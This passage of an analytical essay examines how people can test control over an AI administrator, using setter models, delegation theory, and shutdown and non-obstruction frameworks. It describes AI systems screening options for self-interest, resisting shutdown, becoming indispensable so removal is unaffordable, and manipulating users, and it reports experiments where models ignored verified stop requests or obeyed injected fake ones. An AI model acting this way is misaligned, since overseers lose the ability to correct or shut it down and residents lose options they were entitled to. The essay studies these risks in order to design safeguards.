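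Carter and Shnayderman object that this makes everyone unfree. They take a passage by List and Valentini about a slave and replace the slave with Mark, whose wife could easily stab him while he naps. On List and Valentini's view, her having no wish to stab him doesn't make Mark free, just as a kind master's having no wish to interfere doesn't make the slave free. Laws against murder don't help Mark either, because List and Valentini count possible interference even if the interferer would be punished. List and Valentini allow that freedom can come in degrees, but Carter and Shnayderman think Mark's protection is no more robust than the slave's.

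If they are right, the middle position can't help a town choose an administrator, because residents would be unfree under all three. But it has one advantage for a test of control. It counts a removed option as a constraint whether or not the removal was justified, so nobody can use a good excuse to hide a removal.

### When the setter is right

An administrator may have good reasons for leaving a plan out. The plan to poison the reservoir, for example, might also ruin the AI's cooling system. The AI would then object to the plan, but so would everyone else. If every plan the AI disliked were like this, the AI would screen all its menus, and residents would lose nothing.

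*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) asks how bad it would be to depend on such a system. Luck applies Sparrow's argument to a perfectly good God who could intervene in human affairs at any time. People couldn't overthrow this God or meet him as equals, so by Sparrow's reasoning he would dominate them and they should want him not to exist. Luck thinks anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also notes that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain a republic free of domination.

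The comparison shows that domination might be worth accepting in return for guaranteed goodness. But Luck's God is good by definition, whereas the town would need evidence that its administrator is good.

The administrator's screened menu omits the two plans that residents value most but includes the two they value least, the car park and doing nothing. An administrator that wanted to protect residents from bad choices would have done the opposite. The four best plans for residents are G, F, C and B, and two of those would leave the AI worse off.

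A single menu doesn't prove much. If the administrator drew four of the eight plans at random, it would leave out both F and G about 21% of the time, since 15 of the 70 possible menus contain neither. If this happened in three separate years with similar plans, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since the probability would be about 1%. But the administrator might still have an innocent reason. For example, it might have noticed that plans involving its own land tended to end in expensive lawsuits.

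The town could separate these explanations by changing what the AI stands to lose while leaving the residents' interests alone. Suppose it moves the AI's computers elsewhere, so that the AI no longer loses anything if the land is returned, but lawsuits are as likely as before. If the plan now appears on the menu, the AI had probably been protecting its own interests. If the plan stays off, the lawsuits become a more plausible explanation. The town could also change what residents stand to gain. If the nearest hospital closed and the wing became worth 95 to them, an administrator that cared about their interests should be more willing to offer the wing.

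Residents could also ask for the missing plan. If the administrator refused, it would have to give reasons that someone else could check, though the refusal wouldn't show that it was selfish. An offer would be harder to interpret, because an administrator that knew the town was testing it might offer the land once and then go back to leaving it out. The test would work only if the administrator expected residents to act on the request.

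These tests fail if the AI administrator's wishes and the residents' interests coincide in every situation the town can create, because the administrator would then behave the same way whether it cared about the residents or only about itself. Pettit would say that it still dominates them, while Carter and Kramer would ask how likely its wishes and their interests are to diverge later.

The man with the alcohol cabinet avoids the question of motive because he chose the restriction himself and can end it with a day's notice. A town could similarly tell its administrator to leave out plans that would poison the water, but keep the right to see the list of removed plans and restore any of them. If residents feared restoring a plan in anger, they could require a month's delay without letting the administrator decide which plans were too dangerous to see.

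## Power over the agenda and over what follows a refusal

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to study issues that never come to a vote. In 1961, Robert Dahl published a study of decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He counted people as influential if they got their proposals through. Different people were influential in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that if a powerful group keeps public debate to issues that can't hurt it, a researcher who studies only what the city debated will miss that group's power. They came to call limiting debate in this way non-decision-making, and thought that it worked through a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

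Critics answered that nobody can observe a non-decision. Every town fails to debate many things, mostly because nobody cares about them, so a researcher who suspects suppression could find it anywhere. Bachrach and Baratz replied that suppression usually requires someone to act, for example by threatening people who have a grievance or by sending the grievance to a committee that never reports, and that a researcher can look for those acts. They accepted that where nobody has a grievance, open or hidden, we should presume that people agree. They defended the idea again in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), a reply to their critic Geoffrey Debnam.

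Steven Lukes thought they had conceded too much. He argued in 1974 that power can also keep people from forming grievances. An AI that alone knows which options are feasible would have this power without having to influence anyone. Residents who have never heard of the hospital wing won't complain that it is missing, so a search for grievances would find nothing. A search for acts might do better. If the administrator considered the wing and dropped it, a log of its work would show that, provided the administrator couldn't edit the log.

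### Screening candidates

Candidate screening is easier to observe because people who want to stand for office have to apply. In Iran, the Guardian Council, an unelected body of six clerics and six scholars, decides who may run for president. According to USIP's *Candidates*, a guide from the United States Institute of Peace, 80 people registered for the election of June 2024 and the Council approved six. Five were conservatives and one, Masoud Pezeshkian, was a reformist. DW's *Iran* reports that those barred included the former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the former speaker of parliament Ali Larijani and all four women who had registered.

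The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran's Constitutional Council confirms runoff election results* (2024) that the Council had confirmed Pezeshkian's victory in the July run-off. The election easily passes the simple test, since a different vote would have made a hardliner president, and the difference between the two candidates mattered to many Iranians. But no vote could have elected any of the other 74 applicants.

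We can't learn much from the approval rate alone, because a council that rejected 74 people with no experience and no supporters would have the same rate. There is stronger evidence of screening in whom the Council rejected. It barred a former president and a former speaker, and DW notes that women who registered have been disqualified in every presidential election since the 1979 revolution. But the Council had previously disqualified two of the six candidates it approved in 2024, one of them twice. Either its objections change or it sometimes tolerates people it dislikes, so we can't be sure that this was a screened menu in the strict sense.

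The figure of 80 also leaves out anyone who didn't apply because they expected a refusal, so some of the screening is invisible even here. Still, Iranians can name many of the people they were not allowed to vote for. There would be no such list of the plans an AI administrator rejected unless somebody required one.

### Take it or leave it

The Guardian Council's power comes from removing options. An agenda setter can also get much of what it wants when people are free to reject its proposal, as long as rejecting it leaves them badly off. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how this happens when one body has the sole right to propose a public budget. If voters reject the proposal, they get the reversion outcome, such as no spending or last year's budget.

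Suppose the voter whose vote decides the majority wants spending of 50, and dislikes a budget more the further it is from 50 in either direction. If voters refuse the proposal, spending will be 20. The setter, perhaps a school superintendent who sincerely believes in education, wants to spend as much as possible and proposes 80. The voter accepts because 80 is no further from 50 than 20 is. If refusal would instead leave spending at 0, the setter could get 100.

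For any reversion below 50, the most that the setter can get is 100 minus the reversion:

| Spending if voters refuse | Spending the setter proposes | Difference the vote makes to spending | How far the result is from what the voter wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The vote is decisive in every row. As the reversion gets worse, the vote makes a bigger difference to spending, the setter gets more of what it wants, and the voter ends up further from 50. Someone who measured control by how much the vote changed spending would conclude that the voter in the last row had the most control.

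Measuring the difference by what the voter values gives a better answer. This voter considers 80 and 20 equally bad, so the gap between the two options is zero, and so is the spread of the menu. The setter has made the vote matter a great deal for the budget, even though the voter doesn't care which option wins. This would be harder to see in a real electorate, because other voters would care a lot about the choice, some preferring 80 and others 20.

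If anyone could make a proposal, a rival could offer 50 and win. The reversion wouldn't matter, because no majority would prefer it to 50. The combination of a bad reversion and a monopoly on proposals hurts the voter.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement the department can persuade voters to accept. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters may approve a design so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that, as long as a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

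The model also implies, oddly, that voters can be better off if the setter may raise some taxes without asking them, because refusal then leaves a modest budget instead of none. In the 1970s, the US Congress considered a law that would have required the budgets of federal programmes to be justified from zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that it might strengthen the agencies instead, since nobody in Congress would want a popular programme's budget to fall to zero.

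The same logic applies to the town. If refusing the administrator's only proposal means nothing gets built, an outcome worth 10 to residents, they will accept a car park worth 30. If refusing gets them a park worth 50, the administrator has to offer something at least as good. This protects residents even if they don't know the feasible set, although they still wouldn't learn that they could have had a hospital wing.

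Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the reversion and that the setter can't change it. An AI administrator might be able to lower it without breaking any rule, for example by making itself so hard to replace that refusing its plans would mean losing services the town relies on.

### What happened in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model. The law let each school district raise a certain amount without a vote. That amount was based on the district's finances in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. A district that wanted to spend more needed its voters' approval. The permitted amount varied widely and was often zero, and no current superintendent could have influenced it. If voters got the budget they wanted, the permitted amount shouldn't have affected spending.

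Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per student to stay open. Districts whose reversion budget was just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than those of districts just above it. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 25%, so the effect is probably real but could be fairly small. Closure was a real threat, because some Oregon districts had closed their schools for several months after voters refused a budget.

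Voters also behaved as though state aid didn't exist, although districts received an average of $229 per student and would have received it even if the vote had failed. With this money counted, nearly every district would have been above the closure threshold, so much of the threat depended on the voters' mistake. Ladha and colleagues estimated that the mistake raised proposed spending by about 30% directly, and by another 14.3% in districts where it made closure seem likely. An administrator could therefore benefit from residents' false belief that the reversion was bad.

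Refusing didn't get voters much either. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt. In the other 42, the setter could try again. Sixteen put the same budget to a second vote, three asked for slightly more, and the average proposal fell only from $985 to $973 per student. All 42 eventually passed a budget. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more people who feared a closure turned out for the later votes, and that some opponents may have changed their minds as it came closer.

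Above the closure threshold, proposals rose somewhat as the reversion improved, whereas the simple model predicts that they should fall. Ladha and colleagues point out that the prediction becomes ambiguous when setters are unsure who will vote. That may be right, but it leaves the evidence much stronger for the threat of closure than for the smooth relationship in the table.

Later work mostly supports this narrower claim, at least for large districts. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts in 1975–76 and found that large ones behaved more like setters trying to maximise their budgets, while small ones stayed closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986, also finds that large districts used inadequate reversions and the implied threat of closure to get more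 spending than voters wanted.

The most useful evidence comes from a change in Oregon law. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's budget in dollars after a refusal. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited the setter's ability to use the reversion as a threat. Setters kept their monopoly on proposals, but it gave them much less power.

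School budgets suit the model unusually well because they have one number, one proposer and a fallback set by law. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Applying the 14.3% to other settings would be a mistake, but the mechanism requires only a setter that people can't bypass and a refusal whose consequences they can't accept.

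### Setters who know more, or can ask again

Oregon's voters misjudged the reversion, but they could have looked it up. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, considers a setter who alone knows what would follow a refusal, so voters have to treat the proposal itself as evidence. Suppose our voter, who wants 50, knows only that refusal will leave either 0 or 40. If the voter knew which, the setter would propose 100 when refusal would leave 0 and 60 when it would leave 40. But if the voter took a proposal of 100 as proof that refusal would leave 0, the setter would propose 100 in both cases. So a high proposal can be reliable evidence of a bad reversion only if it might be refused.

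An AI administrator could be in this position whenever it runs the services that a refusal would disrupt. If it warned that rejecting its plan would close the library, residents would need a way to check the warning without relying on the administrator.

A good reversion may not be enough if the setter can make several proposals in a row. Suppose three residents, Ann, Ben and Cal, have 30 each from a fund of 90. The setter can propose new divisions, two votes are enough to pass one, and each division that passes becomes the new reversion:

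| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Setter | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | Ann and Ben |
| Second proposal | 0 | 32 | 1 | 57 | Ben and Cal |
| Third proposal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 87 | Ann and Cal |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, so either supporter could have stopped it by voting no. Both supporters gain from each proposal when it passes, but after three votes the setter has nearly everything.

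Ann, Ben and Cal are short-sighted, but *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that foresight doesn't protect voters from the setter. In its model, voters anticipate later proposals and the setter can't commit to what it will propose next, yet the setter still gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default. This result requires a condition on voters' preferences that holds when there are many ways to divide things up or when a policy has many dimensions. It doesn't apply to a single budget figure on which each voter's preferences have one peak, which is one reason the Oregon safety net could work.

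Every step in the table would pass a counterfactual test that examines one vote at a time. To find the problem, a tester would have to ask what the residents could have kept if they had voted differently over the whole sequence, and who had the right to propose at each stage. The town could limit the damage by allowing only one successful proposal a year, as in Oregon, where voting ended for the year once a budget passed.

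### The right to overrule

So far, the people deciding could at least judge the proposal in front of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) considers cases where they can't, and distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior may have the right to overrule a subordinate but know too little to use it. If some of the possible projects would be disastrous, she is better off approving the subordinate's proposal than picking a project at random.

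In their model, the superior learns about the projects with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior knows enough to choose, she gets B from her favourite project. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite, which gives her a fraction α of B on average, and she approves it. If neither knows, nothing happens. Leaving aside what it costs her to learn, the superior can expect:

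E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6, the superior understands the options 10% of the time and the subordinate understands them 90% of the time. She makes an informed choice in 10% of cases and approves his choice in 81%, and her expected payoff is 58.6. If she gave up the right to overrule him, she would expect 55, provided both of them put in the same effort as before. The right to overrule is therefore worth only 3.6 to her. In general it is worth:

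E × e × (1 − α) × B

If E is zero, the right has no value. A town that learned about feasible plans only from its administrator would be in this position. It could reject any plan, and a counterfactual test would show that rejection changes the outcome. But the town would have no reason to reject one plan rather than another, so the administrator would make the decisions in practice.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates. Thesis examiners who get involved only when the document is finished usually have to accept it, because they have no time left to investigate. An AI that produced a hundred urgent proposals a day could get them accepted for the same reason, without hiding anything.

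The superior could remedy this by learning more, but her subordinate may not want to help, because she would then be more likely to pick her own favourite project over his. In the model, he gains by giving her useful information only if her favourite would give him, on average, more than a fraction e of what his own would, where e is the probability that he finds the good projects. If he finds them 90% of the time, he will help only if her favourite is worth more than 90% as much to him as his own. The better an AI is at finding plans, the closer its interests have to be to ours before it has any reason of its own to explain those plans to us.

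In the model, a closely supervised subordinate also puts less effort into finding projects, because they expect to be overruled. That is a good reason for companies to delegate, but it may matter less for an AI system that searches equally hard whether or not people are likely to follow its advice.

An uninformed superior can sometimes protect herself by demanding proof. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the projects would cause her a loss and the subordinate can prove which one it is. She can then refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one. Residents could similarly demand proof that a plan wouldn't poison the reservoir. Proving that no better plan exists is much harder, because the evidence would have to cover the whole feasible set. The demand also works only if the reversion, meaning what happens after a refusal, is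 acceptable to residents.

### Rules set in advance

A superior who can't find projects herself can still decide in advance which kinds she will allow. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study a superior who can check the project a subordinate chooses but doesn't know what else was available. In the paper's 2008 working version, they explain why it is usually a mistake to allow every project that does more good than harm.

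The example that prompted the research concerns mergers. Suppose a company could make either of two deals, with these invented effects:

| | Gain to the company | Gain to consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Deal 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A regulator that cares about the total and allows any deal with a positive total will get deal 1, because the company prefers it. If the regulator instead blocks deals that hurt consumers, the company will choose deal 2, and the total rises from 6 to 9. But when only deal 1 is available, blocking it loses 6. With these figures, the stricter rule is better if deal 2 is available more than two-thirds of the time.

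Armstrong and Vickers show that, when the subordinate sometimes has a choice of projects, the best rule always forbids some that the superior would like. She loses almost nothing by forbidding a project she barely prefers to no project, and doing so may push the subordinate towards one she likes much more. The rule should be stricter for projects that benefit the subordinate more and, under fairly mild conditions, stricter overall when he has more projects to choose from. But if he has to work to find projects, she may need to allow some that harm her so that he keeps looking.

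This is encouraging for a town where only the administrator knows which plans are feasible, because residents need to assess only the plan they are offered. It also suggests that a more capable AI, which can find more plans, should face a stricter rule. But residents still have to be able to check the plan they are offered, and such a rule can't force the administrator to propose anything.

Suppose residents announce that they will consider only plans worth at least 60 to them. This rules out every park, including plan C, which they would otherwise have accepted. The hospital wing qualifies, but it would leave the administrator 4 worse off than proposing nothing. The administrator therefore proposes nothing, and the town ends up with 10 instead of 52.

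The town can fix this by changing what happens when the administrator makes no acceptable offer. If the administrator would then lose the use of some of its computers for a year, a loss of 5, it would rather offer the hospital wing, and the town would get 75. Residents could still ask for too much. If they demanded at least 80, only the return of the land would qualify, and the administrator would accept the loss of 5 rather than give up 8.

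The superior in Armstrong and Vickers's model avoids this mistake because she knows how common each kind of project is, though she doesn't know which ones are available this time. Residents would have to get that knowledge from somewhere other than their administrator, perhaps from what other towns did with a similar surplus.

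## Tests that vary what people instruct or want

Residents who can't judge an administrator's plans can still ask whether they would be better off without the administrator. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner based a test on that comparison. He called an AI non-obstructive if people do at least as well with it on as with it off, whatever they might want. Unlike the simple test, which changes only how people vote, Turner's test also changes their goals, so we can use it to ask what would happen to residents who wanted a hospital.

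### Every goal in the set

An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set:

V[P, pol(P), on, π] ≥ V[P, pol(P), off, π]

P gives a score to each possible outcome. The function pol(P), short for "policy", describes what people would do if P were their goal, and π describes how the AI behaves. V is the score under P that people could expect to reach, starting with the AI on or off.

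Turner illustrates this with a small game. With the AI off, people can choose between donuts and dogs. When it is on, the AI alone chooses among pancakes, donuts and dogs. If it serves pancakes regardless of what people want, anyone who would have preferred donuts or a dog is worse off. If it picks donuts, it obstructs people who prefer dogs. Any fixed choice obstructs somebody, so the AI can pass the test for a wide range of goals only if what people do still affects what they get.

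This improves on the simple test. If the town could have built a hospital wing without the administrator, an administrator that offers only parks obstructs residents who want a wing, even if it carries out every vote.

The test's result depends heavily on pol, which describes people as they are, including what they don't know. Residents who have never heard of the hospital wing won't campaign for it, however much they care about health, and will vote for the healthiest-looking park instead. If they would have been just as ignorant with the AI off, their ignorance doesn't count against the AI.

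Someone also has to choose which goals to test. Turner leaves out silly ones, such as the goal that nobody ever switch on an AI, which every AI obstructs. He would also accept an AI that obstructs torturers. The town's administrator might use the same reasoning to leave out the goal of getting the town's land back, since wanting the computers gone is close to wanting no AI. The administrator would then pass the test for every remaining goal.

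### Small gains and a movable baseline

An AI can pass by helping everyone a little and withholding most of what it could do. Here are three things that residents might want, with invented scores out of 100:

| Residents' goal | AI off | AI on | AI on, withholding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parks | 45 | 52 | 52 |
| Better health care | 20 | 22 | 75 |
| Housing on the AI's land | 10 | 11 | 90 |

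The administrator improves on the "off" column for every goal, so it is non-obstructive. But it withholds 53 points from residents who want better health care and 79 from those who want housing. Someone who used the inequality as a test of control would miss the screening, because the inequality doesn't use the last column. Turner regards non-obstruction as a weak form of alignment and would prefer an AI that actively empowers people, so he wouldn't be surprised that this administrator passes.

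The "off" column can also change even if the menus stay the same. The score of 10 for housing assumes that the AI's developer keeps the land when the AI is off. If the land went back to the town instead, that score would be 90 and the administrator would fail badly. If the town had closed its planning office years ago and could manage only a poor park by itself, worth 15, the administrator could cut the score of its own parks from 52 to 16 and still pass.

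Turner discusses a similar case in which companies deploy one AI after another to maximise clicks on adverts, and each makes it slightly harder for people to get anything else they want. A weak but well-meaning AI then improves matters a little. It counts as non-obstructive, although people had far more autonomy before the first AI was deployed. Turner proposes comparing the last AI with that earlier world, such as the early 21st century, rather than with the damaged world it joined.

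Other baselines give stranger results. If people would respond to a failed start by switching on a nearly identical AI, the test compares the AI with a near copy of itself. If a hostile AI would otherwise have killed everyone, an AI that kills everyone first counts as non-obstructive. Turner thinks we should read "off" sensibly, by imagining what people could achieve on their own over a month or a year. That is good enough for thinking about what we want from AI, but a town that might replace its administrator because of the result would have to specify the baseline in writing.

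### Collman's objection

Joe Collman, another AI safety researcher, argued that non-obstruction can also be too strict, because it forbids any loss on any goal in the set, however much the other goals would gain. For example, an AI that takes 1 point from one goal and adds 10 to each of the others fails, even though an AI that only adds 1 point to a single goal passes.

This matters because people might make a serious mistake with the AI off. In Collman's example, they turn the world into a paradise for admirers of 1980s hairstyles, and only later realise that they wanted something else. Anyone who really did want such a paradise would do very well with the AI off. A non-obstructive AI has to do as well for them, so it may have to help make the mistake permanent.

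The same rule could stop an AI from sharing useful information. Suppose people don't know whether they want P or Q, and their current plan is ideal for Q but only 40% as good for P. The AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Most people would want to hear about it. But if telling them would lead them to switch, people whose goal was Q would lose 1%, so under the rule the AI would be obstructing them.

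Turner replied that Collman was treating a way of thinking about AI as a rule for an AI to follow. Kepler's laws, for example, describe how planets move but aren't a plan for reaching the moon. Turner also doubted that the "off" world would favour a few goals so heavily, because for each goal we imagine people trying their best to achieve it.

Collman answered that people can try their best and still fail catastrophically. If the test assumes that they act competently, an AI could pass it and still make real people suffer, by arranging matters so that competent people would thrive but anyone who made a mistake would face disaster.

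They agreed on a partial remedy, to allow a small loss, so that an AI might have to deliver only 98% of what people could achieve without it. This permits the better plan for P and Q. Collman still wanted a way to work out how large the allowance should be. A fixed allowance also needs a fixed baseline. If each year's comparison started from where the last one ended, ten losses of 2% would add up to a loss of about 18%.

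Collman had also suggested comparing the AI with what people could do if they knew everything it knows. That would help the town, because residents who knew that a hospital wing was feasible might have built one themselves. He later doubted the idea because an AI might overestimate what people would do with the knowledge and leave them unprotected when they fell short. A tester could reduce that risk by assuming people are well informed only in the "off" world, and requiring the AI to match that result for people as they really are.

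### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt took up Turner's idea in 2023 and asked what an AI would have to do to satisfy it. They study a sequence of five events, which they call a shutdown problem:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The AI acts (D₁), and a person decides whether to ask it to stop (H). The AI then responds (D₂), it stops or carries on (S), and the person ends up better or worse off (utility, U). As before, H = 0 means the person asks the AI to shut down, and S = 0 means it shuts down. A utility of 0 is neutral, and an AI is beneficial if the person's expected utility is at least 0.

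D₂ and S are separate because an AI may try to stop and fail. If it has passed its work to other systems that keep running, it hasn't shut down in the sense that matters.

Obedience means that the AI would certainly stop if the person asked. But that is little use to someone who doesn't know when to ask, so Carey and Everitt add vigilance:

If E[U | what the person knows] < E[U with S = 0 | what the person knows], then H = 0

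E stands for expected value. The person is vigilant if they ask the AI to stop whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better than letting it continue. They may also ask when they don't need to, so someone who always says "stop" is vigilant. Carey and Everitt require the AI to ensure vigilance, which rules out threats, lies and omissions that would keep the person from asking it to stop when they should.

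Their remaining condition is caution:

E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0

Caution means that stopping the AI would leave the person no worse than neutral. An AI that meets all three conditions is "shutdown instructable", and Carey and Everitt prove that any such AI is beneficial. Whenever stopping would be better, the person asks the AI to stop and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good. So the person does at least as well overall as if the AI had stopped, and caution guarantees that stopping is at least neutral.

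### Requests that nobody makes

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker kind of obedience, which considers only requests that people actually make:

P(S ≠ 0 and H = 0) = 0

The weaker condition requires only that the AI never carries on after a request to stop, so an AI passes automatically if nobody ever asks. A chatbot that would ignore any such request still passes if it is so charming that no user makes one. The stronger condition, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, requires the AI to stop when a request is introduced by intervention, so the chatbot fails it.

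The difference affects how engineers might train an AI. One proposal, utility indifference, compensates an AI for being shut down so that it has no reason to seek or avoid a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt can show only that this produces the weaker kind of obedience, even under favourable assumptions. The AI effectively plans as though no request will come, so it may build helpers that nobody can stop. A later proposal, causal indifference, makes the AI plan both for a forced request and for no request. It produces the stronger kind of obedience under somewhat different assumptions.

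Researchers can test real systems by inserting requests themselves. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of AI agents at work, mostly on programming tasks. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models and six kinds of request. Each agent could use a digital signature to check whether the request came from its trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B.

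Some models confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. This happened in 60.8% of the failures in the developers' sessions. One model's explanation was that its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

Four of the models each passed all 3,000 of their tests on developers' sessions. But strict obedience requires a probability of exactly 1, which no finite number of tests can establish. The tests also reused the same 50 sessions. If we count only the sessions as independent, having no failures is compatible with failing in up to about 6% of similar sessions.

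The formula for obedience assumes that the request comes from the right person. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 went from complying every time on one set of tasks to failing 23% of the time. They also hid fake requests in files that the agents read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes, while Fable 5 obeyed one. An AI that stops for anyone may score well on obedience even though it gives control to anyone who can get a message to it.

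These experiments test how the AI responds to a request (D₂) but provide little evidence about what it does beforehand (D₁). The recorded work didn't have to come from the model under test, so an agent that would have talked its operator out of making the request could still pass.

The tests also cover only certain circumstances. Under the definition in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), an AI should stop when asked in circumstances C and shouldn't try to prevent requests in those circumstances. Thorstad is mainly interested in cases where carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, and argues that resistance during harmless tasks is weak evidence about those cases. In an earlier experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues interrupted models that were solving maths problems. The three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow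 shutdown cut this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4.

Thorstad's narrower definition suits the question about catastrophe, but it would be too lenient for a test of everyday control. An administrator could pass by stopping when asked, before it destroyed the town, even if it ignored every other request.

### The chatbot that does the opposite

Carey and Everitt's main theorem connects their conditions, obedience and vigilance, to Turner's non-obstruction. They consider a set of changes in what the person values, along with the resulting changes in behaviour. An AI is non-obstructive if, after every change in the set, the person does at least as well as if the AI had stopped. According to the theorem, obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction if the set contains exactly the changes that preserve vigilance. A change preserves vigilance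 if it never turns a vigilant person into a careless one.

A non-obstructive AI must be obedient. Suppose an AI would ignore a request in just one rare situation. We can imagine a person who makes the request in that situation and cares about it so much that being ignored lowers their expected utility below what shutdown would have given them, however well the AI behaves the rest of the time. A similar argument applies to a lapse in vigilance.

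The theorem therefore relies on a very large set of possible people, some with extreme values. If the set contained only the residents of an ordinary town, an AI with occasional lapses might still be non-obstructive.

Their chatbot example shows why it helps to vary what people want. A conversation is worth 1 to the half of users who like talking to the chatbot and −1 to the half who don't, and stopping is worth 0 to both. Left alone, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they dislike the conversation. But the chatbot can manipulate them into asking for the opposite.

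One version of the chatbot leaves users alone and obeys them. Another manipulates them into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. As a result, users who like the conversation still get to continue and the others get to stop. Both versions have an expected utility of 0.5.

Now suppose that users stop caring about the conversation and just want the chatbot to obey them. If being obeyed is worth 1 and being disobeyed is worth −1, the results are:

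| | User cares about the conversation | User just wants to be obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves users alone and obeys | 0.5 | 1 |
| Manipulates users and does the opposite | 0.5 | −1 |
| Always shuts down | 0 | 0 |

Shutting down scores 0 in the last column because it obeys the half of users who asked to stop and disobeys the other half. The manipulative chatbot scores −1 because it disobeys everyone. This makes it obstructive, even though it gives users exactly the conversations they originally wanted.

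Carey and Everitt call this chatbot "shutdown aligned", because it stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Their definition counts even the manipulated users as vigilant at first, because the chatbot never carries on when stopping would be better, so users never need to ask it to stop. But it fails even the weaker kind of obedience, because users who like the conversation are manipulated into asking it to stop, and it carries on.

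### Making shutdown unaffordable

An AI can obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI that administers a town takes over the water supply and the payroll, and the staff who used to run them leave. The AI then starts to govern badly. On a scale where 0 is how well the town did before the AI arrived, keeping the AI running is now worth −20 to residents, and shutting it down would be worth −50.

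The administrator would stop if anyone asked. Residents are vigilant, because they have correctly worked out that stopping would be worse. By the theorem, the administrator is non-obstructive. Yet the town is worse off than before and can't end the arrangement without making things worse still. Caution rules this out, because −50 is below 0, and in effect limits how bad an AI can make the reversion outcome.

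*The Veto Variable* (2026) suggests why an AI might behave like this. An AI that treats its goal as settled sees human intervention as interference with no corrective value. It could avoid that interference without disobeying anyone by making sure that nobody wants to interfere.

Turner's original test would flag this administrator even without a separate condition. In his "off" world, people never switched the AI on, so we would compare −20 with 0. Carey and Everitt ask what would happen if the AI stopped after it had already acted, so they compare −20 with −50. Both alternatives are called "shutdown" or "off", but an AI that has been running for years can change only the outcome of the second.

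The formula for caution is also more lenient than it sounds, because it uses an average. If stopping the AI would be worth 10 to residents in nine years out of ten and −50 in the tenth, the average is 4 and the AI counts as cautious, even though stopping it in the tenth year would harm residents too much to be a realistic option. A town that wanted a usable off switch at all times would have to apply the condition to each year separately.

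The three conditions together don't rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. As long as the cure outweighs the manipulation, a vigilant person has no need to stop the AI.

Vigilance and caution are also hard to check, because both formulas contain the person's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who could write down this utility could build an AI to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, using interpretability tools to detect lies, and training AIs to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

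Nayebi (2025) objects in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that this reliance on human utility limits the framework's practical use. Nayebi's alternative gives an AI five separate objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. In a one-round game, an AI with these priorities always waits for a person's approval.

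That still isn't enough to make the AI beneficial. Nayebi proves that an AI can accept correction and still do harm on average, and that one can resist correction even if it does good on average. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, so the guarantee still depends on difficult judgements about value, in the form of assumptions about the people and the situation.

The truthfulness objective also allows screening. It requires every message from the AI to be true, so an AI that sends no message satisfies it. An administrator that never mentioned the hospital wing would also satisfy it.

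### What an off switch leaves open

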